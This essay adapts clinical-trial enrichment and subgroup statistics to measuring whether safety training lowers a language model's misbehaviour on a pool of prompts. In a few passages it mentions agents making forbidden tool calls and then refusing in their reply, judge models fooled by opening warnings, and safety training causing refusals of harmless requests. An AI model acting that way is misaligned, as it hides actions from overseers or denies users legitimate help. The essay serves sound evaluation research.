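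These tests can also estimate how many units respond. In *Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null*, Caughey, Dafoe and colleagues (2021) reanalysed data on chromosome damage in 20 people exposed to benzene and 20 similar controls. They concluded with 90% confidence that benzene does or would cause damage in at least 15 of the 40. The same calculation for prompts would give a minimum number that respond, but would not identify which ones.

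The evaluator has to choose m in advance, because trying several values and reporting the best result inflates false positives. A large m suits a rare response, and a small m suits a common one. *Randomization Tests for Distributions of Individual Treatment Effects via Combined Rank Statistics* (Kim, Su and colleagues, 2026) puts the statistics for several values of m on a common scale, takes the largest, and compares it with the largest values that chance would produce. In a trial of teacher training, this combined test suggested that about half of the trained teachers benefited, whereas a poorly chosen single test suggested that only a small minority did.

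Rank tests need outcomes that differ in degree. A single answer either shows misbehaviour or doesn't, so nearly all the ranks tie. An evaluator would have to use each prompt's rate of misbehaviour over many reruns, or score how harmful each answer is. *Treatment Effect Quantiles in Stratified Randomized Experiments and Matched Observational Studies* (2022) extends the tests to experiments divided into groups, so they would suit harm scores grouped by prompt.

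### The largest difference on a single prompt

A simpler approach is to test each prompt separately and check whether the largest fall is too large to be due to chance. With 200 prompts, a few will show large falls by luck, so each test must be stricter. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, which reduces 2.5% to 0.0125% per prompt.

With 24 runs of each model on every prompt, a prompt passes if the new model has at least 13 fewer bad runs than the old one. An unresponsive prompt passes about once in 9,000 tries, so the chance of a false alarm across all 200 is about 2%. A responsive prompt passes about 15% of the time, so the chance that at least one of the ten passes is roughly 80% (78% by a normal approximation and 81% by an exact calculation).

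This takes 9,600 runs. A test of the average on the same runs would have only 51% power, because it adds the noise from 190 unresponsive prompts to the signal from ten. The largest-difference test avoids most of that noise, but it requires a strict threshold.

Testing each prompt separately still takes twice as many runs as screening and confirming. It runs every prompt 24 times, although ten runs are enough to drop most of the unresponsive ones, and it judges each prompt only on its own runs, whereas the confirmation stage pools the selected prompts in a single test. It does identify which prompts respond, but only one or two of the ten at this sample size. Identifying eight would take about 60 runs of each model on every prompt, or 24,000 runs in all.

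### Counting moderately large differences

An evaluator can also count the prompts on which the number of bad runs falls by a fairly large amount. With 20 runs of each model per prompt, chance alone produces a fall of seven or more on an average of about four of the 200 prompts, and produces nine or more such prompts less than 2% of the time. In the running example, the expected count is about 11, and the count is nine or more about 84% of the time. This method takes 8,000 runs, but the evaluator has to guess a good cutoff in advance.

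Higher criticism, which Donoho and Jin analysed in 2004, tries all the cutoffs. It sorts the n p-values, calls the i-th smallest pᵢ, and calculates

HC = the largest value, over i, of √n × (i/n − pᵢ) / √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))

Here i/n is the share of prompts with p-values of pᵢ or less, and pᵢ is the share expected by chance. HC is therefore the largest excess of small p-values, measured in standard errors. With only 200 prompts and yes-or-no answers, the evaluator should simulate how large HC gets by chance.

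Donoho and Jin showed that, when the number of units n is very large, higher criticism detects any effect that the best possible test could detect, without knowing how many units respond or how strongly. Using only the largest difference works as well only when at most about n^(1/4) units respond, and the average becomes competitive when about √n respond. For 200 prompts, those numbers are about 4 and 14, but the theory is only a rough guide for a set this small.

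Another test adds up the squared changes on all prompts and subtracts the total expected from noise. It counts rises as well as falls, so a significant result shows that behaviour changed but not that it improved.

The table gives the approximate number of runs each method needs for 80% power on 200 prompts, all of which start at 50% misbehaviour. The last column uses one of the two screens from the earlier example, with either 10 or 20 runs per model, whichever needs fewer runs in total.

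| True change | Average | Squared changes | Largest fall | Screen and confirm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 prompts fall by 2 points | 19,600 | 134,000 | 790,000 | 23,600 |
| 50 prompts fall by 40 points | 700 | 1,600 | 5,600 | 4,100 |
| 10 prompts fall by 40 points | 19,300 | 7,000 | 9,600 | 4,800 |
| 10 prompts fall by 20 points | 78,000 | 27,000 | 35,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 prompts fall by 40 points | 490,000 | 33,000 | 18,000 | 9,600 |
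| 100 prompts fall by 14 points, 100 rise by 10 | 19,000 | 4,000 | 25,000 | 4,700 |

Halving the effect on ten prompts roughly quadruples the number of runs needed by every test that doesn't use selection, so the ranking of those tests depends mainly on how many prompts respond. When 15 prompts respond, testing the average and testing the largest fall each take about 8,500 runs. When 50 respond, testing the average takes fewer runs than the screening stage alone.

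Selection is the most efficient method in all three rows with ten or fewer responsive prompts. In the rows for ten prompts with a 20-point fall and two prompts with a 40-point fall, chance variation in the screen reduces the power to between 70% and 75%, so selection's advantage is slightly smaller than it looks.

### Learning the subset during a trial

The adaptive signature design, which Freidlin and Simon introduced in 2005, splits a trial's patients in half, much like the FDA's example of a search for a genetic marker. Investigators first test the overall effect in all patients at the 4% significance level. If that test finds no significant effect, they use one half to build a rule that predicts from gene activity who will benefit, then test the drug at the 1% level among the predicted responders in the other half. The two error rates add up to 5%.

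*The Cross-Validated Adaptive Signature Design* (Freidlin, Jiang and Simon, 2010) makes fuller use of the data by dividing the patients into ten parts and classifying the patients in each part with a rule built on the other nine. Every patient is used both to build rules and to test them, which invalidates the usual p-value. The investigators therefore repeatedly shuffle the treatment labels, rerun the whole procedure each time, and count how often the shuffled data give a result at least as strong.

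The table shows the power of each design in their simulations of 400 patients, where 25% of patients respond on the control treatment.

| Sensitive patients | Their response rate on the drug | Overall test only | Original design | Cross-validated design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 30% | 61% | 91% |
| 10% | 70% | 18% | 19% | 45% |
| 20% | 70% | 51% | 54% | 73% |
| 40% | 60% | 86% | 84% | 84% |

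As with prompts, the advantage is greatest when few patients respond strongly and disappears when many respond. The simulated patients followed the same kind of statistical model that the prediction rule assumes, so real gains may be smaller.

For a language model, the rule would have to predict from a prompt's topic or wording whether the intervention affects the model's behaviour on it. If the ten affected prompts have nothing in common, rerunning the prompts can still find them, but no such rule can.

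An evaluator can still divide the error rate this way, using the screening runs to test the average at 4% and the confirmation runs to test the selected list at 1%. In the running example, the first test would detect the effect only about 22% of the time, and the stricter second test would need about 1,150 runs instead of 800. In return for the extra runs, the evaluator gets a chance to detect a broad effect that the list might miss.

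When investigators have one promising measure but no cutoff for it, they can use the adaptive threshold design, which tries a set of cutoffs and keeps the strongest result. *Biomarker-Guided Adaptive Trial Designs in Phase II and Phase III* lists it as a variant of the signature design. *Genomic Biomarkers for Personalized Medicine* explains that investigators repeat the search on data with shuffled treatment labels and compare the strongest results, so that trying many cutoffs doesn't inflate false positives. An evaluator could do the same with a score for how closely each prompt resembles the safety training data.

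Chernozhukov and colleagues developed a similar approach that works with any machine-learning method. They split the units at random, train a model on one half to predict the effect on each unit, and sort the other half by the model's predictions. They then compare the average effects in the groups with the highest and lowest predictions. Bad predictions reduce power but don't cause false positives, because the model is trained on different units from those being compared. Because a single split might give a lucky result, they repeat the process with many splits, report the median estimate and double the median p-value.

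### Changing who enters the study

*Drug-Diagnostics Co-Development in Oncology* notes that the adaptive signature design doesn't change who can enrol. In adaptive enrichment, investigators look at early results and may then restrict recruitment to a subgroup. PANDA's online guide to the method, *Adaptive Population Enrichment (APE)*, describes TAPPAS, a trial of a drug for the rare cancer angiosarcoma. The investigators named one subgroup in advance, patients with skin tumours.

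The investigators planned to recruit 120 patients and then calculate the chance that the trial would end with a significant result. If that chance was below 30% for all patients but at least 50% for the skin subgroup, they would recruit only patients from that subgroup from then on. The early results showed no benefit in either group, so the trial stopped without restricting recruitment.

The design controls false positives in two ways. Investigators calculate a separate test statistic from each stage's patients and combine them with weights fixed in advance:

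Z = w₁Z₁ + w₂Z₂, where w₁² + w₂² = 1

If the drug does nothing, Z₂ has the same distribution whichever group the investigators recruit, so the choice of group can't inflate the error rate. They also use closed testing, so to claim a benefit in the skin subgroup, they must reject both the hypothesis of no benefit in that subgroup and the joint hypothesis of no benefit in either the subgroup or the full population.

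An evaluator with a few named groups of prompts, such as different languages, could use this method to keep the first-stage runs in the final analysis. PANDA states that the correction becomes more severe with more groups. With 200 separate prompts, fresh confirmation runs are simpler and probably cheaper.

The evidence that adaptive enrichment saves resources is mixed. *Point estimation following two‐stage adaptive threshold enrichment clinical trials* describes it as more efficient than a single-stage trial because it concentrates on people likely to respond. Du, Rosner and Rosenblum (2018), in *Phase II Adaptive Enrichment Design to Determine the Population to Enroll*, simulated early trials used to choose the population for later ones. The two-stage design was no better for choosing the population than a single-stage trial of the same size, but it gave fewer people a useless or harmful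 treatment. That is a strong reason to use it in medicine, but it hardly matters for prompts because rerunning them in a test harms nobody.

Frieri, Rosenberger and colleagues (2023), in *Design considerations for two-stage enrichment clinical trials*, keep the stages separate, as in screening and confirming. They use the first stage to estimate a biomarker cutoff and the second to test the drug in patients above it. They warn that a poor estimate of the cutoff can ruin the second stage.

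Suppose, in their model, the drug has no effect on average, and the first stage overestimates by 60% how steeply the benefit rises with the biomarker. The investigators will then set the cutoff too low, and the true effect above it will be only 63% of what they planned for. If they planned for 80% power, they will have about 42%.

### Letting a language model propose the hypotheses

An evaluator may not know what kind of change to look for. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, use one language model to suggest what may have changed and another to test those suggestions. They group prompts by subject, collect answers from the original and modified models, and split the prompts in each group into two sets. The first language model reads about 20 pairs of answers from one set and writes a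 hypothesis about how the original and modified models differ.

The second language model then scores how well individual answers from the other set fit the hypothesis, with no label showing which model wrote them. If the hypothesis describes a real difference, the scores for the two models should differ. Pope and colleagues test this for every hypothesis and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and accepts the hypotheses with the k smallest, where k is the largest number for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m. This limits the expected share of false findings among the accepted hypotheses to 5%. Bonferroni is stricter because it limits the chance of any false finding.

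One of their tests used a version of Llama 2 that had been made to unlearn the Harry Potter books. On prompts about personality and values, none of the 135 hypotheses passed. On sentence completions about people and other named subjects, about 10 of 50 passed, and those that passed described blank, vague or incorrect answers. The difference was small. Given one answer from each model, the scores would order them correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

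The method also found that another model often brought up Belarus, Albania or the Soviet Union in unrelated answers after the researchers edited ten facts in it. A simpler test based on "yes" or "no" answers showed almost no change. Generating and testing each hypothesis cost about 9 cents.

These results are weaker evidence about concentrated effects. To check the method, Pope and colleagues instructed a model to adopt each of 36 personas, and the method recovered all of them. But such an instruction affects nearly every prompt, and about 99% of the prompt groups produced a hypothesis that passed. The researchers acknowledge that the method can miss narrow effects and rare failures. If the ten responsive prompts in the running example were scattered across many subjects, few groups would contain more than one or two of them. The method might well identify the subject if all ten were about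 doses of medicine.

### Choosing a method

If the effect is probably uniform, the evaluator should test the average effect and use the runs on as many different prompts as possible. This method also needs the fewest runs when a large minority of prompts respond strongly, as in the row with 50 responsive prompts.

If the evaluator can name the responsive subset in advance, testing only that subset takes the fewest runs. If all ten responsive prompts are known, about 25 paired runs would be enough. If the evaluator is unsure about the subset, splitting the error rate between a test of the subset and a test of the full set protects against a wrong guess.

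**If the subset is small and unknown**, screening and confirming usually takes the fewest runs, and smaller subsets need more careful screening. An evaluator who has only a fixed set of existing runs can use higher criticism or squared changes instead. The largest-difference test is worth the extra runs when the evaluator wants to identify particular prompts, for example to repair them.

**If the training may do harm on some prompts**, selecting only improvements is risky. In the last row of the earlier table, the screen would keep about 37 prompts, and the confirmation stage would correctly find a fall of about 10 points on them but miss the rise on 100 others. With about the same number of runs, the squared changes would show that behaviour had changed. The evaluator could then run separate confirmation tests on the apparent improvements and the apparent harms.

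## What does an effect in the selected subset say about everything else?

In the running example, a successful confirmation stage shows that safety training lowers misbehaviour on the list of 33 selected prompts. It doesn't show that the model is safe, even on those prompts. Training didn't change the model's behaviour on about 25 of the 33, so the trained model still misbehaves in about 40% of its runs on the list. The confirmation stage doesn't run the other 167 prompts, on which the trained model misbehaves almost half the time.

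The effect on the whole pool of prompts has two parts:

overall effect = selected share × effect there + remaining share × effect elsewhere

The selected prompts make up 16.5% of the pool and improve by 9.7 points on average, so they contribute 1.6 of the 2 points. The other 0.4 comes from the roughly two responsive prompts that the screen missed. Averaged over the 167 unselected prompts, their improvement is only 0.5 points.

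The confirmation stage measures only the first part, and the second has five times the weight. If the training raised misbehaviour by 2 points on the unselected prompts, the overall effect would be about zero, but the confirmation stage would give the same result as before.

The shares should also reflect how people use the model. If requests like the 33 selected prompts make up 2% of what users send, an improvement of 9.7 points on them lowers overall misbehaviour by about 0.2 points, and the effect on all other requests gets a weight of 98%. An evaluator may give extra weight to rare requests that could lead to serious harm, but should then report the result with and without that weighting.

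### Auditing the prompts that the screen dropped

To estimate the effect on the unselected prompts, the evaluator can draw some of them at random and run both models on them again. Reusing the screening runs would bias the estimate, because the screen dropped prompts on which the training happened to look bad. In those runs, the training would seem to raise misbehaviour on the 167 dropped prompts by about 5 points, when it actually lowers misbehaviour by 0.5 points.

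In the running example, an audit with 800 fresh paired runs on unselected prompts has a 95% margin of about 5 points in either direction. Narrowing it to 2 points takes about 4,800 paired runs, or 9,600 runs in all, which is twice as many as the whole two-stage study uses. The evaluator may therefore have to report that the training works on the list but that its overall effect is unknown.

An audit is much cheaper when the trained model rarely misbehaves on the unselected prompts. Suppose the evaluator runs it n times and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

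(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n. With no failures in 300 runs, the limit is 1%, and with none in 3,000, it is 0.1%. One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

This also limits the harm the training could have done. If the trained model misbehaves on at most 1% of runs, the training can't have raised misbehaviour by more than 1 percentage point. The evaluator needs runs of the original model only to find out whether the training caused the low rate.

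The rule requires independent runs, so each run needs its own randomly drawn prompt. Ten runs on each of 30 prompts also make 300, but some prompts may fail every time while the rest never do. In that case, 300 clean runs count as only 30 independent observations, and up to 10% of prompts could still fail. Even a limit of 0.1% allows 1,000 failures in a million uses. The limit also applies to typical requests, whereas an attacker will search for the prompts that fail.

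### When the selected measure improves and patients die

Heart attack survivors who have frequent premature heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, and the FDA puts the increase at fourfold for those with more than ten such beats an hour. Some drugs suppress these beats, but early trials found no improvement in survival, which critics blamed on weak suppression. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) therefore first gave patients a drug openly, then randomised only those whose premature beats fell by at least 70%.

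By March 1989, 1,727 of 2,309 patients (75%) had passed this screen, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). In the encainide and flecainide comparisons, 56 of 730 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. The risk of death was 2.5 times as high on the drugs (confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and the investigators stopped this part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final counts as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

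The drugs had suppressed the premature beats, as intended. The FDA thinks they probably also caused dangerous heart rhythms by a separate route. It doesn't blame the enrichment design, because the randomised stage counted deaths, which exposed the harm. If the investigators had counted only premature beats again, they would probably have declared the drugs a success.

The judge's score for a language model can mislead in the same way. The judge might count an answer as safe because it opens with a warning, even though dangerous instructions follow. Scoring new runs with the same judge wouldn't reveal the mistake.

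The confirmation stage should therefore measure something closer to the harm, such as whether the instructions would work or whether the code has a security flaw. For an agent, the log of tool calls is better evidence than the final message, since Cartagena and Teixeira found models that made a forbidden call and then refused the request in their reply. Missed failures also weaken an audit. If the judge misses 30% of them, the upper limit on the failure rate after n clean runs rises from 3/n to about 4.3/n.

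### Harm in the screening stage

Some patients died during CAST's open stage, but the investigators couldn't tell whether the drugs were responsible, because every patient was taking one and some deaths are expected soon after a heart attack.

*Events in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial (CAST)* (Wyse, Hallstrom and colleagues, 1991) reports on 318 patients who survived the open stage but didn't enter the randomised one. Of these, 8.5% died or had a cardiac arrest that doctors reversed, compared with 4% of the 942 patients on placebo. But the excluded patients were older and had weaker hearts, and their rate didn't differ significantly from that of similar patients on placebo. The raw gap reflects which patients the screen removed and can't show what the drugs did to them. Comparing a trained model's misbehaviour on selected and dropped prompts has the same flaw. The evaluator has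 to compare the models with and without the safety training within each group of prompts.

The investigators continued with a third drug, moricizine, in CAST II. They changed the entry rules to recruit patients at higher risk of serious arrhythmias (*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, 1992) and added a control group to the screening stage. In the first 14 days, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 on placebo or no treatment. (The FDA reports 19 deaths on moricizine and 1 in the comparison group.) The investigators stopped the trial early.

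The later stage alone would have given little warning. For that stage, the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010) lists 49 deaths or cardiac arrests from arrhythmia on moricizine and 42 on placebo, a difference that chance could easily produce.

The screen in the running example has a control of this kind because it runs both models on every prompt. Averaging the screening runs over all 200 prompts gives an unbiased estimate of the overall effect, with a margin of about 3 points, and needs no extra runs. This estimate is too imprecise to detect a 2-point fall but would usually reveal a 5-point rise.

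Even this average misses harm on prompts that were never in the pool. A pool of dangerous requests can't show whether the trained model has started to refuse harmless ones or answer them badly. For example, the safety instruction for medical chatbots lowered the rate of correct diagnoses on complete cases. An audit therefore also needs ordinary requests and a score for how useful the answers are.

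People can also apply a finding of harm beyond the group that investigators studied. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly extended CAST's result from heart attack survivors to people with many other heart conditions, without direct evidence. According to CAST's preliminary report, nobody knew whether the result applied to other patients.

### A result that lost its qualifications

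Aripiprazole is an antipsychotic that doctors prescribe to prevent new episodes of bipolar disorder. *Aripiprazole in the Maintenance Treatment of Bipolar Disorder* (Tsai, Rosenlicht and colleagues, 2011) found that the drug's approval for this use depended on a single randomised withdrawal trial, in which most of the people who enrolled never reached the randomised comparison.

| Stage | Patients |
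|---|---|
| Enrolled | 633 |
| Began open treatment with aripiprazole | 567 |
| Completed it, with at least six weeks of stable mood | 206 |
| Entered the randomised comparison | 161 |

Over the next 26 weeks, the risk of relapse at any given time was about half as high for patients who stayed on aripiprazole as for those who switched to placebo (hazard ratio 0.52, interval 0.30 to 0.91). This supports continuing the drug for a while in people already stable on it. It provides little evidence about the 361 who left during open treatment, for reasons including side effects and lack of benefit.

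Tsai and colleagues also suspect that stopping the drug abruptly caused some of the relapses. On placebo, 19 of 83 patients had a manic relapse in the first 26 weeks, but only four did in the following 74 weeks, compared with three on aripiprazole. This pattern fits a rebound, but the evidence is weak because only 27 patients on placebo and 39 on aripiprazole entered the later period, and 12 in total completed it.

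They calculate that fewer than 1.3% of patients completed 100 weeks on aripiprazole, which is too harsh because most of the people in that calculation left before randomisation. About 9% of those randomised to the drug finished, which is still far too few to show whether it works over two years.

Later authors mostly repeated the conclusion without the qualifications. Of the 80 articles Tsai and colleagues found that cited the trial in connection with maintenance treatment, only 20 gave any figures from it and only four mentioned any limitation. People citing a safety training result could just as easily repeat that it "cut misbehaviour by 10 points" and leave out "on 33 selected prompts".

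### How much to study the unselected group

The FDA uses the term "marker-negative" for patients who lack the trait used for selection. It encourages investigators to include some of these patients in most trials that provide the main evidence for a drug, unless earlier studies or a strong understanding of the mechanism show that they won't respond. Including them is more important when investigators are less certain about the cutoff or about how marker-negative patients respond.

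The marker-negative group can be smaller than the main one, and it will usually be too small to give a definite answer. Measuring a small effect can take a very large trial. For example, a combination of isosorbide dinitrate and hydralazine was approved for heart failure after a trial of 1,050 patients. The trial enrolled only patients who identified as black, because earlier trials had suggested a strong benefit in that group. The effect in white patients seemed to be perhaps a third as large, and the FDA says establishing it would have taken 16,000 patients.

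The need for evidence also depends on how many marker-negative people will receive the drug and what it might do to them. If only 10% of patients are marker-positive and doctors treat everyone, harm to the other 90% could outweigh the benefit. Doctors can avoid this by testing patients first. Developers who release a fine-tuned model usually can't do the same, because the training affects its answers to every prompt. An adapter that switches on only for risky prompts is a partial exception.

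The closest medical parallel is an antibiotic that doctors must give before they know which organism has infected the patient. The FDA accepts a main analysis restricted to patients who turn out to have an organism the drug targets, but wants investigators to weigh benefits against risks in everyone who took the drug. By the same reasoning, an evaluator can test for a benefit on the selected prompts but should look for harm across everything users are likely to ask.

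The results of an enriched study hold for the population studied, and the FDA can approve a drug on that evidence alone, provided the labelling doesn't overstate who will benefit. The FDA also considers enriched studies useful as proof of concept, to show early on that a treatment can work before anyone pays for larger trials. Unselected trials have a weakness too, because the average effect can be good even when many patients gain nothing.

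Selection doesn't always change the result much. *Effect of a Run‐In Period on Estimated Treatment Effects* matched 34 cardiovascular trials that began with a run-in to similar trials that didn't. The ratio of their effects on mortality was 0.97 (interval 0.91 to 1.03), where a value below 1 means that the run-in trials showed more benefit. But run-ins often remove people who take their pills irregularly or can't tolerate the drug, and selecting for an observed response instead could change the result far more.

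Comparing results from different selections is harder to defend. Lehert argues that enriched withdrawal trials and ordinary trials study such different populations that comparing their results directly is invalid. Developers who screen two safety recipes separately face the same problem, because each recipe gets its own list of prompts. One recipe may show a larger effect only because its screen was stricter. To compare the recipes fairly, developers need to run both on the same prompts.

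### What to report

The FDA wants investigators to describe the selection and explain how it affects the interpretation of the results. For example, if only half of the screened patients passed, the report should give that figure and discuss what response to expect in the whole population. The table adapts this advice to the running example, with an audit of 800 paired runs on unselected prompts. The effects in the table are the results such a study would give on average.

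| Item | In the running example |
|---|---|
| The pool | 200 prompts, with their source and the kinds of request they leave out |
| The selection rule | At least three fewer bad runs after training, out of ten for each model |
| The share kept | 33 of 200 prompts (16.5%) |
| Result on selected prompts | Misbehaviour falls from 50% to 40%, by 9.7 points (interval 3 to 16) |
| Result on unselected prompts | Misbehaviour falls from 50% to 49.5%, by 0.5 points (plus or minus 5) |
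| Overall effect on the pool | A fall of 2 points (plus or minus 4) |
| Effect weighted to expected use | A fall of 0.7 points (plus or minus 5), if 2% of requests resemble the selected prompts |

The report should include the rates after training as well as the changes, because someone deciding whether to release the model needs to know how often it still misbehaves. It should also identify who or what judged the answers, and include how often that judge missed real harm in a sample that people checked.
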